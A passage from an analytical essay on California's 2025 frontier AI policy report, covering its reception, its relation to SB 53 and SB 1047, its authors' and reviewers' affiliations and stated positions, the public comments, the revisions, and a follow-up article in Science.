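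Jonathan Mehta Stein, whose California Initiative for Technology and Democracy had co-sponsored three AI bills the year before, mainly criticized this generality. He read the draft as mostly advising California to "wait and see", feared that it would slow bills on known harms, and asked for more concrete legislative advice. His description seems too harsh, because the final report warned that the opportunity to set rules might not last and that inaction could have severe consequences if the worst predictions were right. But he was right that the draft left most of the details to legislators, and the final report did too.

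Governor Gavin Newsom's office released the final report while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In his office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), Newsom presented the report as proof that California would keep making policy. He thanked the experts but did not commit to SB 53 or any other new bill. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Steve Wimmer, an adviser to the coalition, welcomed the report's warning about "irreversible harms" and said the real test would be turning it into concrete policy.

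### What SB 53 shared with the report

According to PYMNTS, SB 53 requires developers to disclose more about safety risks and strengthens whistleblower protection. Both measures match the report's recommendations. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a press release that the bill turned AI companies' voluntary commitments, including those on safety evaluations and cybersecurity, into law. This was close to the report's "trust but verify" approach, which relied on companies' expertise but would let outsiders check their claims.

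It is harder to say how much SB 53 took from the report. SB 1047 had already included published safety protocols and whistleblower protection, and CalMatters described SB 53 as a scaled-down version of that bill when the draft report came out. Wiener could have carried over both provisions without any advice. The report's clearest contribution was to give him political support from the governor's advisers for parts of a bill that the governor had vetoed.

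The press release for SB 53 from Newsom's office introduced the Working Group as led by experts including Li, the "godmother of AI". About eleven months earlier, opponents of SB 1047 had cited her against that bill. Mowshowitz's prediction was about what the governor would do, so Newsom's signature on a law about frontier developers is stronger evidence against it than the report is.

### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

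Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). The announcement of his appointment mentioned his work for California among his qualifications. Cuéllar said the need for governance combining "private sector dynamism with civic responsibility" had never been more urgent.

At that point he planned to leave Carnegie, return to Stanford and lead two programs there. Instead he joined Anthropic to run its policy work and its relations with governments. In Anthropic's announcement, he said that democracies "must set the terms" on which AI advances, and warned of "enormous risk and growing inequality" if they chose badly. In September 2024 he had spoken more generally of benefits and risks.

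Both appointments came well after the final report, and his plans in January suggest that he did not yet expect the second, so neither is evidence that he had an interest in Anthropic while advising California. Anthropic's position on SB 1047 also differed from that of Li's investor. Anthropic declined to endorse the final bill explicitly, but told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

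## Who wrote, advised on and reviewed the report

The three co-leads wrote the final report with 20 other people. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie. Bommasani, a computer scientist, was first author of the 2021 paper that introduced the term "foundation model", and Li was one of his many co-authors. Singer also belonged to two Oxford research groups, one on China policy and one on AI governance.

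The credits next list five senior advisors. Daniel Ho is a Stanford law professor who also holds posts in computer science and political science. Percy Liang of Stanford and Dawn Song and Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley are computer scientists. Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of internet law, is listed under both Carnegie and Harvard.

The other 13 authors formed a writing and editing group. Ten were from Stanford: Ruth Appel, Sarah Cen, A. Feder Cooper, Elena Cryst, Lindsey Gailmard, Anka Reuel, Drew Spence, Alexander Wan, Angelina Wang and Daniel Zhang. Meredith Lee and Inioluwa Deborah Raji were from Berkeley, and Ian Klaus was from Carnegie. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the group's work included writing first drafts, editing and analyzing feedback, but they did not record who did what.

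| Listed institution | Co-leads | Lead writers | Senior advisors | Writing and editing group | Reviewers of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Berkeley | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Carnegie | 1 | 1 | 1 (also Harvard) | 1 | 0 |
| Harvard only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| None given | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 24 |

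Stanford supplied 14 of the 23 authors, Berkeley five and Carnegie four. Stanford's majority comes entirely from the writing and editing group, since the three institutions had one co-lead each and the more senior roles were fairly evenly spread. Most of the staff time therefore probably came from Stanford, but the count is a poor guide to whose opinions prevailed, because it gives a co-lead and a copy editor the same weight.

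The authors' earlier research helps explain the report's recommendations. In 2023, before SB 1047 existed, Cuéllar, Ho, Liang, Bommasani, Raji and Gailmard wrote a law review article with others on whether governments could feasibly require AI companies to disclose information, register, obtain licenses or undergo audits. In the same year, a federal advisory committee recommended adverse event reporting for AI. According to a footnote in the final report, some of the report's authors had helped write that recommendation. Bommasani had also written about how to sort foundation models into tiers. He and Liang helped create an index that scores AI companies on transparency, and the report uses it as evidence that companies disclose too little.

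Much of the report's policy advice drew on its authors' earlier work. This made them well qualified to write it, but it also meant they were partly reviewing literature they had helped create. They also relied on the international review led by Yoshua Bengio for their account of AI's capabilities and risks. Bommasani, Liang, Raji and Song had contributed to that review, as had Bengio, Jessica Newman and Arvind Narayanan, who were among the reviewers of the California draft.

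### The reviewers

Bommasani and colleagues described the review by 24 named people as external. None of the reviewers was an author, but 15 came from a university that also had a credited author. Eleven of these worked at Berkeley or Stanford, including Susan Graham, DJ Patil, Pamela Samuelson and Ion Stoica, who are listed under the Berkeley college that Chayes leads as dean. The remaining four of the 15 were at Harvard Law School, where Zittrain teaches.

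These ties do not mean that the reviewers were lenient, since academics often criticize their colleagues' work. But the Working Group published neither the reviewers' comments nor its reasons for choosing them, so readers have only the names to judge by. Some reviewers have no obvious tie to the three institutions, including Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Helen Toner of Georgetown. No reviewer is listed with a company affiliation.

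The report lists two reviewers, Miles Brundage and Jason Elliott, without affiliations. Brundage had been a policy researcher at OpenAI, and Elliott had been Newsom's deputy chief of staff. Elliott's knowledge of what the state government could carry out may have been useful, and there is no sign that he asked for any particular change. But the Working Group had presented its work as independent scholarship, and it would have been better to disclose his former role under the governor who requested it.

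The 24 people reviewed the draft, but the credits don't indicate that they approved it or saw the final text. Their names should therefore not be read as endorsements of the report, especially the names of reviewers who had taken sides on SB 1047.

### Signed positions on SB 1047

Apart from Li, four contributors had signed public documents about the bill. Gonzalez and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who reviewed the draft, were the first two signatories of the September 2024 *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto it. The letter listed 228 signatories, including a few duplicates and several people from Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Li's company. The signatories said they favored regulation that was "grounded in evidence" and made AI safer, but expected this bill to stifle open-source development and discourage investment and small businesses. Gonzalez, whose objection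 was close to Li's, added that it would "kill open-source development of models", on which AI research, including safety research, depends.

Bengio and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who both reviewed the draft, had supported SB 1047. On 7 August 2024, the day after Li's article appeared, they and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no license, let companies assess their own risks, and did not impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault. They also strongly endorsed its whistleblower protections. A week later Bengio defended the bill again in his reply to Li.

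Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that Lessig also joined a second group of academics, who called the bill a "solid step forward" while admitting that it did not address every risk. Axios named nobody else in that group. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted more than 70 academic supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), but named only a few of them. Other reviewers of the report could have been among the unnamed academics.

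CalChamber reported that AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford had signed a statement against the bill, but it did not name them. The signers from Berkeley included faculty members, and those from Stanford were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. If that description is right, Ho and Liang did not sign, but some of the Berkeley professors or younger Stanford writers could have.

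Li and Gonzalez are the only two of the 23 authors known to have signed a position on SB 1047, and both opposed it. The two known supporters were reviewers, who could advise but did not control the text. This might suggest that the authors leaned against the bill, but two people are too few to establish that, and the other 21 may have held any view or none. Their views can't be inferred from their institutions either, since Russell, who signed the letter of support, was at Berkeley, like Gonzalez and Stoica.

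### The public comments

The Working Group published an online feedback form with the draft on 18 March 2025 and accepted responses until 8 April. The form required only an email address and had five optional questions, including where scientists were struggling to reach consensus and how Californians could benefit from frontier AI. None asked whether respondents agreed with a particular recommendation, so the responses cannot be used to measure support for the recommendations.

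Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, a fairly even spread, although "industry" could mean a frontier developer, a start-up or a trade association. The Working Group had promised not to publish individual responses or attribute comments, and it summarized the submissions without names.

Some respondents published their submissions, including the AI Alliance, whose *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* answers the form's questions. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members, including Berkeley and Anyscale, where Stoica is executive chairman. Berkeley and Anyscale therefore had ties to the review and to an organization that commented on the draft, but neither necessarily wrote or approved the submission.

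The Working Group focused its summary on criticism and left out most of the praise to save space. It also said it disagreed with many of the critics. Readers can see what people objected to, but not how many objected or how the objections compared with the support.

### What changed and what did not

Some respondents thought the draft's account of AI was out of date, especially on risks. The authors added several paragraphs of new evidence, much of it from AI companies' own documents. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

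With these additions, the final report expressed more concern about catastrophic risk than the draft had. They also fit the prediction Bengio, Hinton and their co-signers made in August 2024, that within a year more capable models would make the need for SB 1047's basic measures more evident. But the new evidence was about the danger, so someone could accept it and still think SB 1047 was a poor response.

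The revision changed the discussion of thresholds in a direction that the bill's critics would have preferred. Everyone who commented on thresholds based on computing power accepted that they had significant flaws, but some considered them useful and necessary, while others wanted the authors to reject them more firmly. The authors strengthened their critique of relying on training compute alone. They added, for example, that distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, makes it hard to decide how much computing power to count. They still allowed for training compute as a first filter.

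Respondents also asked for more on whistleblowers, including how new protections would relate to existing law. The authors added a discussion of people who are not employees, explaining that covering contractors would improve accountability but might require companies to set up more reporting channels. Their list of revisions describes this change as "whistleblower protections for non-employees", but they did not recommend for or against covering contractors.

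Another addition dealt with the First Amendment, since a law that makes companies publish information may count as compelled speech. Bommasani and colleagues advised that courts are more likely to uphold such a law if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. They also clarified that their proposed safe harbor would protect outside researchers and not AI companies, so a developer could not cite the report to support its own legal immunity.

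The final report kept the draft's historical comparisons to tobacco and oil companies, although some respondents complained that AI companies are more cooperative because they voluntarily publish safety reports and test their models. The report states that its authors do not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives, and adds that it is not yet clear whether the companies' public commitments will lead to real accountability.

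They also did not fill the main gap in their proposal for adverse event reporting. Respondents had asked them to define terms such as "adverse event" and "harm" precisely and to explain in detail how the system would work. The authors put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition but did not write one. A legislator would still have had to decide which harms a company must report, which is likely to be the most disputed part of such a law.

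These changes are difficult to credit to any particular person or sector. The authors attributed the revisions to further review, feedback and the pace of change in the field. Some of the new evidence appeared only after the comment period had closed, so they might have added it even if nobody had complained.

### The article in *Science*

The co-leads restated their shared view in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, which *Science* published on 31 July 2025, six weeks after the final report. Its 20 authors include all three co-leads, both lead writers, three of the senior advisors (Ho, Liang and Song) and two of the draft's reviewers (Narayanan and Stoica). The final report already cites the article, so the two texts developed together and the article does not independently confirm the report.

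Much of the argument is the same, including the advice on training compute. The authors wanted policymakers to use existing evidence and to adopt rules that produce more of it, such as disclosure requirements, monitoring of harm after release and protection for outside researchers.

The article is more direct in places, and recommends that policymakers "require major AI companies to disclose more information about their safety practices", especially to the public. Stoica signed it less than a year after he asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. His signature is much better evidence of agreement than his place on the list of reviewers, and it suggests that some opponents of the bill could accept mandatory transparency.

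The authors also gave more attention to defenses outside AI companies. Someone who used a model to design a biological weapon would still need materials to make it, so governments could regulate the suppliers as well as the model. This would also reduce the danger from people who do not use AI. The approach could complement rules for developers, but it could also appeal to people who want fewer of those rules.

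Another proposal was "if-then" protocols, which set out in advance what policymakers will do if particular evidence appears. A state could decide, for instance, to begin stricter testing once models pass a certain measure of danger. People who disagree about when that will happen could still agree on the response. This would have suited the dispute over SB 1047, in which both sides appealed to evidence but disagreed about how much was necessary before the state acted. They would still have had to agree on the measure, and the article acknowledged deep divisions over what counts as credible evidence. In its summary, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Stanford HAI likewise expected that "forging consensus will be difficult".

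The article confirms that the co-leads agreed on transparency and the use of evidence. It does not discuss SB 1047, liability for other people's misuse or a shutdown requirement, so it does not show whether Cuéllar and Chayes shared Li's main objections to the bill.

However, the authors disclosed interests that the California report had left out. Li listed World Labs. Cuéllar listed seats on the board of Inflection AI, a company that has built its own large models, and on the advisory board of Stanford HAI, Li's institute. Song and Liang listed ties to AI companies, and Stoica listed his posts at Databricks and Anyscale. The statement had no such entries for Chayes, Ho, Bommasani or Singer. It gives no starting dates, so it does not prove that Cuéllar was on Inflection's board while he was advising California. But he had the seat by the time the article appeared, and the final report had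 identified him only as president of Carnegie.
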